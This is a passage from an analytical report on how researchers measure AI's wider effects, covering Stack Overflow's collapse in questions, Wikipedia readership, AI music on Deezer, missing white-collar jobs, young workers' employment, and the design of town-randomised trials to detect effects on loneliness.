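*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) avoids part of this problem because it uses data from a freelance platform that introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters, so the data show who had access. Access made letters fit the job more closely and brought workers more replies from employers. Across the platform, however, the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a reply fell by 51%, which a worker who tried the tool would not have seen from their own extra replies.

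About half of the correlation remained, so a simulation that assumes letters carry no information may overstate the harm. Employers also adapted by putting more weight on applicants' work histories, which limits their own losses but hurts capable newcomers without one. However, applicants save the hours they used to spend on letters, and good programmers who write clumsy English are no longer penalized for it.

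### The questions programmers stopped posting

On Stack Overflow, programmers post questions and others answer them for free. Anyone can read the answers, so a single one may help thousands of people. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead gets a quick private reply that adds nothing to the public archive.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) contains the best-known early estimate of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow. Weekly posts (questions and answers) fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers compared this decline with activity on four similar websites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not officially access ChatGPT, and two were mathematics sites, a subject the free version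 handled badly at the time. Relative to these sites, activity on Stack Overflow was down by about 25% after six months.

They regard 25% as a minimum because some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway, so the comparison sites probably lost posts to it too. The method is now hard to repeat because chatbots have become good at mathematics and China has its own, which leaves few unaffected sites for comparison.

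The later drop was much larger. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives the number of new questions from the site's public database.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the peak year | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Programmers posted 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Counts for individual months are inexact. For June 2026, KIberblick gives 1,705 questions and PPC Land gives 1,076, though both use the same database. The database also leaves out deleted questions, so the fall was probably slightly larger than these counts show.

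#### How much of the fall is due to AI

The website was declining before ChatGPT. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the rules on AI content also disrupted it, so AI can't account for the whole decline. Many newcomers had long found the website unfriendly. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained low score.

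These explanations can account for only a small part of the fall. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that pace, programmers would have posted about 58,000 questions in September 2026, sixty times the actual number. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) projected the earlier trend differently for 30 programming languages and found about 80% fewer questions than expected three years after ChatGPT's launch. The fall was steeper for widely used languages, which AI models had more material to learn from. The share of programmers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to surveys reported in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

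The early decline probably caused some of the later decline. When fewer people visit, questions take longer to get answered, so even programmers who dislike chatbots have less reason to post. This further drop would still be an effect of AI's spread.

#### Whether the lost questions were valuable

The archive would have lost little if people had only stopped asking basic questions it had already answered. Han and colleagues found that easy questions did decline fastest. They used an AI model to grade a sample of questions about Python, a popular programming language. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7% within three years, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The grades are rough, since four trained people who graded 324 questions all agreed on only 124.

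But those are shares of a shrinking total. If Python questions are typical, the number of advanced questions programmers posted each month fell 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,250 in December 2025. Easy questions declined even faster, and in September 2026 programmers posted only 969 questions of any kind.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the loss went beyond beginners' questions. In the first six months, the votes posts received hardly changed, and experts cut back about as much as novices. A later University of Auckland study followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

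None of this shows that programmers are worse off. Suppose 1,000 of them run into the same fault in new software. In the past, one might have spent three hours getting an answer on Stack Overflow and the other 999 five minutes each reading it, for a total of about 86 hours. If a chatbot solves the problem for each of them in three minutes, the total is 50 hours and everyone saves time. If the chatbot can't solve it because nobody has written about the fault, and each programmer works on it alone for two hours, the total is 2,000 hours. The existing archive helps AI models with old software, so any loss should show up mainly in new problems.

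Stack Overflow's head of community argued that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). That is a fair description of the 50-hour case, but it fits the 2,000-hour case badly because that knowledge never reaches the public.

Similar changes may be happening elsewhere. *Coding Alone?* reports that on GitHub, the code-sharing website, the link between how much individual programmers produce and how much they take part in public discussion has weakened. Contact with new people and other projects fell less than other interactions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also point to a harm to competition. When people ask a chatbot, its developer keeps the conversation and can learn from it, whereas any company could learn from a public post. A shortage of new human writing would also worsen the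 model collapse described earlier if developers found no substitute.

### Fewer people on Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. PPC Land reports that total visits still rose, because traffic from automated crawlers grew by more than human traffic fell. Anyone who watched only total traffic would have thought that readership was growing. The 8% figure depends on how well the Foundation can tell people from bots, some of which imitate human readers.

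The figure compares one year with the next and has no control group, so it can't isolate the effect of AI. The Foundation blamed both AI answers and social video platforms, where younger people especially look for information. An experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, described by PPC Land, provides better evidence that AI answers keep people away from websites. When Google's AI summaries appeared above the search results, people clicked through to other websites 39.8% less often, and they did not rate their searches as any better.

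A reader who gets the correct date of a battle from a summary loses nothing by skipping the Wikipedia article, but Wikipedia may lose a future editor or donor, since both usually start as readers. Other people would eventually get worse articles as a result. Research cited by Han and colleagues found that growth in views and edits had stagnated, particularly for content that AI can readily supply. An 8% fall in reading is still much smaller than the decline at Stack Overflow, and on its own it is not evidence about the encyclopedia's quality.

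### More papers on fewer topics

Using AI appears to benefit individual scientists' careers. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, later published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

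The researchers found that, across science as a whole, AI was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists. They argue that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws people towards established questions rather than new ones. Each scientist has good reasons to work where there is more data, and none of them can tell from their own publications that the overall range of topics is shrinking.

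The career figures don't measure AI's effect on a given scientist's career, because early adopters may already be more ambitious or better funded, and large laboratories have both more data and more papers. Selection could also affect the range of topics if already crowded fields adopted AI first. The data span several eras of AI, so much of the AI use the study counts is older machine learning rather than chatbots.

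*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI tends to be more novel and more cited. This result and the previous study's can both be true, because a paper counts as novel if it differs from earlier work, and many papers can differ from earlier work in the same direction. Similarly, AI ideas can improve each story in a collection while making the stories more alike.

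Whether a narrower range of topics is a loss also depends on how much research is done. Suppose 100 papers written without AI cover 60 topics and 100 written with it cover 57. If AI lets the same scientists write 200 papers, those papers may well cover more than 60 topics together. The narrowing could even be useful if it concentrates effort on problems that scientists can now solve. It would be harmful if it drew effort away from neglected questions that would have mattered later, but researchers can't count the discoveries missed as a result.

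### Music that is uploaded but seldom played

The French streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to the company's October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). On peak days, they make up more than half of all the new music it receives. The share first passed half in July, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). But AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of what Deezer's users stream.

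Even that overstates how much people listen to AI tracks. Deezer found that up to 85% of these tracks' streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone had used bots to play them and collect the royalties. At 85%, if AI tracks get 20 of every 1,000 streams, only three of those 20 are genuine.

Few people hear AI tracks on Deezer, perhaps because they don't want to, but also because Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and its own playlists. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries commissioned by Deezer, 97% could not tell AI tracks from a human one in a blind test. People might play far more AI music on a service that recommended it freely.

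People also come across AI-generated music without knowing. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), a newer survey, reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data suggest that 57% of people have some. The 57% figure is consistent with AI-generated music's small share of streams. If one saved track in a hundred were AI-generated, 57% of people with 84 saved tracks would have at least one.

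Fake streams harm other musicians when they draw royalties from a shared pool. Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from royalties, so the damage depends on how many it misses, which it can't count. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to emphasise the problem. It also pays to store and check millions of unwanted tracks, and now plans to delete those that nobody has played for months.

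A flood of content could also make good music harder to find. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, include this in a model of a market for digital goods. Each buyer gets the value of the product, minus its price, minus a cost of clutter equal to

β ln(1 + ηD)

where D is the amount of AI content, η sets the scale and β measures how much clutter bothers people. In their calculations, more AI content always raises welfare when β is 0.5, because prices fall and clutter matters little. When β is 2.5 or more, welfare falls sharply as AI content expands. These values are assumptions and not measurements, but the comparison helps explain Deezer's figures. A filter that hides unwanted tracks keeps the cost of clutter low, so a service can receive an enormous number of them without its listeners noticing much.

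### Who is known to have lost

The size of a change in these records is a poor guide to how much harm it did. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by 99%, but no one has measured a resulting loss to programmers. An increase of a few cents in the price of a litre of petrol, however, directly cost drivers money.

| Case | Who lost, on the evidence so far | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol prices | Drivers | Petrol stations, by nearly as much |
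| Cover letters | Able applicants, and clients who wanted to hire them | Weaker applicants; anyone who saves time on letters |
| Stack Overflow | Not measured | Programmers who get faster answers |
| Wikipedia | Not measured | Readers who need only a quick fact |
| Science | Not measured | Scientists who use AI |
| Music | Other musicians, if fraud goes undetected | Mostly fraudsters |

The petrol study has the strongest evidence that adopters jointly caused an effect that none of them caused alone, but that effect was mostly a transfer from buyers to sellers. The cover-letter studies come closer to showing a loss for society as a whole, because a client who hires the wrong person gets worse work and nobody gains what the client loses. But their estimate of that loss relies on a model and covers only freelancers who apply in writing to strangers.

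Researchers have counted posts and visits on public knowledge websites, and papers in science, but they haven't measured what people got from them. For Stack Overflow, they could come closer by timing how long programmers take to fix faults in software released after most of the questions stopped. If new faults take no longer to fix than old ones did, the decline in questions is little more than a change of habit.

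## National statistics on work and well-being

The records of a website or a market cover only the people who use it. National statistics come closer to covering everyone, including graduates who never got an interview and pensioners who have never used a chatbot. A national average also includes spillovers that a trial misses because they affect its treatment and control groups alike. But the average changes for many reasons besides AI, so the effect of AI is hard to isolate.

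### What a national average leaves open

Suppose average life satisfaction falls from 50 to 47 as AI spreads. AI caused the whole drop only if the average would otherwise have stayed at 50. If a recession would have brought it down to 46 anyway, AI raised it by 1 point. If it would have risen to 52, AI lowered it by 5 points. Nobody can observe what the average would have been without AI, so researchers have to estimate it, usually by extending an earlier trend or by comparing groups that AI should affect differently.

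Recent history makes it especially hard to attribute changes in national statistics to AI. Within about three years, a pandemic closed offices and schools, millions of people began working from home, inflation and interest rates rose sharply, and ChatGPT launched. Any of these could have affected hiring or loneliness, and researchers can observe only one sequence of events in each country.

Averages can also mislead about who is affected. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. In the 1930 US census, states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the United States. This happened because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. Similarly, if loneliness rose most in cities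 where AI use grew fastest, the lonelier people might not be the ones using AI. The opposite mistake is to assume that what holds for individuals also holds for groups. Much of the dispute about teenagers and phones is over whether researchers have made this mistake.

### White-collar jobs that never appeared

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicts. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Even if those 700,000 jobs came back, white-collar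 employment would be 800,000 below the trend.

The researchers say that companies are reducing their workforces by hiring fewer people, not by laying workers off. For example, a bank with 1,000 office staff might normally lose 100 people a year and hire 120. If it starts using AI and hires only 100 a year, after three years it will have 1,000 staff instead of 1,060, without having dismissed anyone. Its records will show nothing unusual, and the 60 people it would have hired won't know they were affected. If 25,000 employers did the same, the country would have 1.5 million fewer jobs than it otherwise would, without any layoffs.

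A missing job doesn't necessarily mean an unemployed person, because many of the people who would have worked in offices probably took some of the 4.4 million jobs created elsewhere, perhaps for less money. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how much lost income workers as a group recover, and the result of "The AI Layoff Trap" depends on that number.

#### How the gap depends on the trend

A small change in the assumed growth rate changes the gap substantially over nearly seven years. The table shows roughly how large the gap is if white-collar employment would have grown faster or slower after 2019 than the 2005–19 path implies.

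| Assumed growth without AI or other shocks | Missing jobs |
|---|---|
| 0.4 points a year faster | 2.4 million |
| Same as the 2005–19 path | 1.5 million |
| 0.4 points a year slower | 0.6 million |
| 0.7 points a year slower | About none |

An estimate by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, shows the same sensitivity. *Three Million Missing Jobs* used data up to February 2026 and found a gap twice as large. Levanon extended the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. Those were years of steady expansion, whereas the period from 2005 to 2019 includes the deep recession that began in 2007. The two estimates probably don't cover exactly the same jobs, but Levanon's gap is also larger as a share of the expected number of jobs, at about 8% compared with 4.5%.

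Neither period is obviously the right comparison. As baby boomers retire, the number of working-age Americans grows more slowly, so employment might have grown more slowly than in either period even without AI.

#### Over-hiring and interest rates

Irwin and Brown report that the researchers also name higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes. The timing supports these explanations, since employment in the core white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Companies can't have reorganised around a product that hardly anyone had tried, so something else probably started the decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

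Levanon doubts that over-hiring explains much of his gap. The information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of it. He also argues that banks, insurers and law firms never over-hired, because white-collar employment had only just returned to its trend by late 2022. But this argument also depends on the trend used. If the trend grew more slowly, employment was already above it in late 2022, and some of the later fall would be a correction.

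He also argues that a temporary disturbance would produce a gap that narrows, while this one keeps widening. That is evidence against a temporary shock. But a gap measured against a rising line widens whenever employment stays flat, in this case by more than 600,000 jobs a year. Any lasting cause of slower growth would therefore produce the same pattern. One possible cause is moving office work abroad. American manufacturing went through something similar in the 2000s. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that factories had 3 million fewer jobs in 2006 than in 2000 because of a recession, trade with China and offshoring, although unemployment averaged only 4.6%.

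RAISE US also has a stake in how people see the problem. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), it started with more than $500 million for retraining and related programmes, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. These interests could lead it to overstate or understate the problem, since a group that helps displaced workers is needed more if the problem is serious, while AI companies would prefer not to be seen as the cause.

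### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can compare jobs that AI is likely to affect with jobs it is unlikely to affect, instead of extending a trend. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with records from the payroll company ADP. Its main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million American workers in each month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups, ranked by how far language models could take over or speed up the work.

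Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

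The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, and reduced hiring also explains the missing white-collar jobs. Young people already working in exposed occupations did not become more likely to lose or leave their jobs. The declines in young workers' employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them, while their employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

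#### Testing the rival explanations

Interest rates don't seem to explain the pattern. In a sample of firms followed since 2018, young workers' employment fell by 17.9 percentage points in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes this to 17.8 points. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work. But the gap kept growing after rates stabilised and then fell. It also remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so over-hiring by technology companies can't fully explain it.

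Adjusting for education makes more difference. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls from 18 points to 9. It is unclear from the data which figure is closer to AI's real effect. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of that effect. But the 9-point gap is more accurate if graduates were struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

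The exposed occupations were also following an unusual trend before ChatGPT. Their relative position rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom by November 2022. The remaining 17 came afterwards and left exposed jobs well below their starting level. A return to normal would not explain that further drop, but another lasting change, such as remote work, could. One study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed its method as closely as they could with payroll data, the link remained.

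A more serious doubt is whether ADP's clients are typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 points in the payroll sample but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey. The survey's 95% confidence interval runs from a 5.5-point widening of the gap to a 1.1-point narrowing, which excludes the payroll figure. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the national decline may have been much smaller. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as an early warning, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

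### Denmark's missing intercept

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 to find out which people and workplaces had adopted AI. All the workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and teaching. The researchers used government records to track their monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. A difference-in-differences comparison of chatbot users with non-users shows almost no effect on earnings or hours, and rules out average effects larger than 2%. The result holds even for daily users and for those who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day.

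In Denmark, the share of early-career workers in several exposed occupations also fell, by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, but the fall was not concentrated at firms that adopted AI. About 43% of workplaces encourage chatbot use, and the data rule out an effect larger than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. Adoption there could therefore explain at most 0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 points of the fall, or roughly a quarter.

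Any comparison of AI users with non-users misses changes that affect both groups alike. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the missing intercept. For example, a firm that has not bought a chatbot may still postpone hiring a junior accountant because it expects AI to do the job in two years. If all firms do this, comparing adopters with non-adopters will not reveal the delay in hiring.

Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think that the missing effect is small. The 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of the country's hours and earnings. In their model, firms that adopt AI can affect other firms only by changing their own hiring or pay, and they changed neither. And 99.5% of workers who had not used chatbots said AI had not affected their earnings. These arguments are fairly convincing for people who already have jobs but weaker for people who were never hired, because the survey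 covered only those already employed in the 11 occupations and the model does not rule out firms cutting back on hiring in anticipation of AI.

An earlier version of the study was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The new version keeps the result on earnings and hours but focuses more on how work is changing. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People often change occupation because they have found better pay, so AI may not explain all of the faster growth.

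In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see promise in comparing firms that adopt AI with those that don't, but note that firms choose whether to adopt, that adoption is hard to measure, and that the comparison misses both responses made in anticipation of AI and effects on the wider market. The Danish records also stop in December 2024, and the American gap has grown since then. So AI may have had little effect on established workers while making it harder for young people to get a first job, or something else may be holding back young people in both countries.

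Prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI is already reducing employment, according to a *Wall Street Journal* survey described in Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) of the Federal Reserve judge the effects on the labour market to be small and mixed so far, with some evidence of an effect on early-career workers.

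### Gains that are just as uncertain

AI's benefits are also hard to find in national statistics. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending on data centres and their equipment rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of that increase went on imports, which add nothing to American output. Rising share prices during the building boom also encouraged people to spend more. The building and this extra consumer spending together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

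The estimate comes from using one of the Federal Reserve's models to simulate the economy with and without the boom, and Furman warns that this is only one model. The estimate covers what the boom added to spending and leaves out any gain from workers getting more done with AI. Furman thinks such gains are starting to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues find that American productivity growth has risen, but that most of the rise seems to predate generative AI. Levanon is more confident about these gains, because output in white-collar sectors has kept growing while employment has stalled.

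Furman's figures also show how one technology can push a national total in two directions. The labour force has about 170 million people, so a 0.3-point fall in unemployment corresponds to roughly 500,000 people. If AI tools had meanwhile left 500,000 other people unemployed, the unemployment rate would not have moved. In the national total, a builder who gains work at a data centre offsets a graduate who doesn't get an office job, even though they are probably in different towns.

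The boom may also affect people who have nothing to do with AI. When spending rises in an economy near full employment, the central bank keeps interest rates higher than it otherwise would, which makes it more expensive to build a house or a factory. Spending on non-residential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. Furman doesn't attribute that fall to AI alone, and AI's share of it could not be worked out from the national figures.

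### Teenagers, phones and two ways of measuring harm

A similar dispute about teenagers has gone on for much longer. Rates of depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls, rose in the United States and several other countries in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread. Researchers still disagree about whether the technology caused the increase.

*The Association between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, analyzed individual responses from three large surveys covering more than 350,000 American and British adolescents. There are many reasonable ways to measure well-being and technology use, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and its negative association with well-being was only slightly larger than that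 of regularly eating potatoes.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argued against phones in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), has two main objections. The first is that average screen time is the wrong measure because it combines social media with films and homework, and girls with boys. He and his collaborators find larger correlations between social media and poor mental health among girls. The second is that the harm affects whole groups. When everyone else in a class has a phone, a child without one has fewer classmates to play with, and a girl who quits social media alone may lose touch with her friends. Haidt's claim is largely about c in the equation, but correlations between individuals can reveal only b.

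An association between digital technology use and adolescent well-being may matter even if it explains only 0.4% of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. If the whole association were causal, and a generation's average use rose by 2 SD, well-being would fall by about 0.13 SD. By Rose's reasoning about small shifts in a population's average, the share of adolescents more than 2 SD below the old average would rise from 2.3% to about 3.1%, an increase of roughly a third. But the correlation may not be causal, since unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for comfort.

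Haidt's second objection is a good reason not to treat small correlations as proof of safety, but it isn't evidence of harm. The same argument would apply to anything that spread through schools in those years. National trends can't provide that evidence either, because they differ between countries and also reflect changes in how doctors screen for depression and how hospitals record self-harm.

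#### What would separate the two views

The two sides expect different results when whole groups change their behaviour.

| Evidence | If effects are small and individual | If harm works on groups |
|---|---|---|
| One teenager quits | Little change | Little change, or feels left out |
| A whole school or town quits | Little change | Clear improvement |
| Teenagers who never used social media | Much the same everywhere | Worse off where most others use it |

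The first row is the easiest to study, but it can't distinguish between the views. The study of Facebook's launch at American colleges is relevant to the second row and found some harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain. Researchers would have to follow non-users in places with high and low use to fill in the third row, and few studies do this.

#### School phone bans

School phone bans change the behaviour of whole groups, but only for part of the day. In England, Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 schools with strict or relaxed phone rules and found no difference in mental well-being. Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during school hours, but not significantly less overall. Schools weren't randomly assigned to strict or relaxed rules, so the study isn't strong evidence that bans never help. It does suggest that banning phones in school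 leaves most of a teenager's phone use unchanged.

Studies of school phone bans that came in at different times have found more effects. In Norway, Sara Abrahamsson (2024) found that bans in lower secondary schools were followed by less bullying, better grades for girls and far fewer specialist consultations for girls' psychological symptoms. In Florida, David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, as schools enforced it, and that test scores improved in the second. On the whole, these results favour bans, more clearly for learning and behaviour than for mental health. A ban can also work by removing a distraction from lessons, which wouldn't confirm Haidt's account of why teenagers became depressed.

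#### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that fail to do so. This is a much larger change than any school ban. A teenager's friends should lose their accounts at the same time, so the law also comes closer to testing whether social media harms groups and not only individual users.

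Early in 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This is evidence that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many children stopped using social media, since one child can have several accounts, open a new one or watch videos without logging in. It also doesn't measure whether anyone feels better.

Australia's law barring children under 16 from holding social media accounts has been in force for less than a year, so a change in teenagers' mental health would be weak evidence for or against it. The law took effect across the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare towns that have it with towns that don't. They can compare children just under 16 with those just over, but the two groups share schools and friends. If 16-year-olds also spend less time online because their younger friends have left, the comparison will understate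 the law's effect.

### Loneliness, learning and trust

No national statistics on loneliness, learning or trust appear to be firmly linked to AI so far. Concern about all three predates chatbots. Scores in several major school tests were falling before ChatGPT launched, and Americans' trust in the news media had been declining for decades. To attribute a further decline to AI, researchers would first have to show that the decline sped up, and then rule out everything else that changed at the same time.

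AI's effect on loneliness may also be too small for ordinary surveys to detect. If a quarter of adults use AI daily and it makes each of them lonelier by 0.10 SD, the size of the effect in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the national average rises by 0.025 SD, ignoring any spillover. A survey would need about 25,000 people in each of the two years compared to detect that rise reliably. A survey of 10,000 would probably find no significant change even if AI had made 60 million people slightly lonelier.

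## How a country could measure the effects of AI use

A statistics office could learn more about AI's effects than it does from existing surveys by planning its measurements before the next widely used AI feature is released. The methods already exist, but the order of the steps matters, and developers hold some of the necessary data.

### From a worry to a measurement

The planners must first name a harm and who bears it. "AI makes people lonelier" could refer to a user who talks to a chatbot instead of friends, or to a friend who gets fewer calls. A workshop described in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* called for clearer categories of chatbot harm and more standard ways to measure them. Participants also stressed the difference between a harmful outcome, such as loneliness, and the mechanism behind it. Long hours with a chatbot may be one such mechanism, but someone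 can spend more time with a chatbot without becoming lonelier.

A country should measure an outcome that surveys already record. For example, a common short questionnaire on loneliness covers how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. Surveys have years of earlier answers to questions like these, and nobody chose the questions to make AI look good or bad.

The country then needs a baseline, preferably from several rounds of the survey, because it can't tell from a single round whether loneliness was already rising faster in some places than in others. About half of American adults were using chatbots by early 2026, so it is too late to get a clean baseline for chatbots in general. A country can still record one before the next product spreads, such as a voice companion or an AI tutor for every school.

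A survey that measures outcomes such as loneliness should also ask about AI use. If separate surveys cover the two, researchers can only compare group averages, and may wrongly draw conclusions about individuals from them (the ecological fallacy). The survey should ask people how they use AI, how much their friends use it, and what they would otherwise be doing. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, including time-use diaries, short questions sent to people's phones during the day, and repeated surveys of the same people. Each has gaps. Phone and browser records leave out what people do offline, and people's memories of their own behaviour are unreliable.

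Details of use matter because an average can hide harm concentrated in a small group. The Centre for Future Generations, in *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, argues that measures such as total screen time combine so many kinds of people and activities that they will inevitably show a small average effect, whether or not some users are seriously harmed. Researchers can partly solve this by also reporting how many people pass a fixed threshold and by choosing in advance which groups to examine. But the Centre's argument, like Haidt's objection to small correlations, isn't itself evidence of harm.

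Researchers can separate AI's effect from everything else only if some places get a feature before others. They can sometimes find such staggered releases. For example, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT across 31 markets on 24 August 2026, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026). Researchers could compare those markets with others, but a few dozen countries differ in too many ways for them to detect a small effect. Releasing a feature to towns in random order would be much more informative.

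Before any results arrive, the researchers should publish how large a change would count as a harm and how large as a benefit. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a feature with no effects has a 64% chance of producing at least one statistically significant result.

They should also commit to publishing null results. If 20 countries test a harmless feature, about one will find a significant effect by chance. Readers who see only that country's study will believe in an effect that doesn't exist.

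### A trial with 200 towns

A developer could release a companion feature in 100 randomly chosen towns and withhold it from another 100 for a year. An independent team would then interview 50 randomly chosen adults in each town, whether or not they use AI, about loneliness. Comparing the two sets of towns would measure the feature's combined effect on users and the people around them. Separating the effect on users from the effect on others would require two-stage randomisation.

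The 10,000 interviews contain less information than 10,000 interviews with unconnected people, because residents of a town share its employers, bus routes and weather. Suppose the correlation between two people's loneliness scores is 0.02 if they live in the same town and zero otherwise. Each of the 50 people then overlaps slightly with 49 others, which increases the variance of the town's average by a factor called the design effect:

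1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

The 5,000 interviews in each group of towns are therefore equivalent to about 5,000 / 1.98 = 2,525 independent ones. Under the earlier formula for statistical power, the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is √(15.7 / 2,525), or about 0.08 SD.

| Towns | People interviewed in each | Total interviews | Smallest effect reliably detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.079 SD |
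| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.059 SD |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.056 SD |
| 1,076 | 50 | 53,800 | 0.034 SD |

Adding towns helps much more than adding interviews. Even if the team interviewed an unlimited number of people in 200 towns, it couldn't reliably detect an effect below 0.056 SD, because chance differences between the towns would remain. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, the size of the shift in Kalla's trial of covert persuasion, would take more than 1,000 towns.

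Measuring people before the trial makes its results more precise. If people's earlier scores correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier scores removes about half of the variation in the later ones. If town averages correlate as strongly, 200 towns are enough to detect an effect of 0.056 SD, and about 550 are enough to detect one of 0.034 SD.

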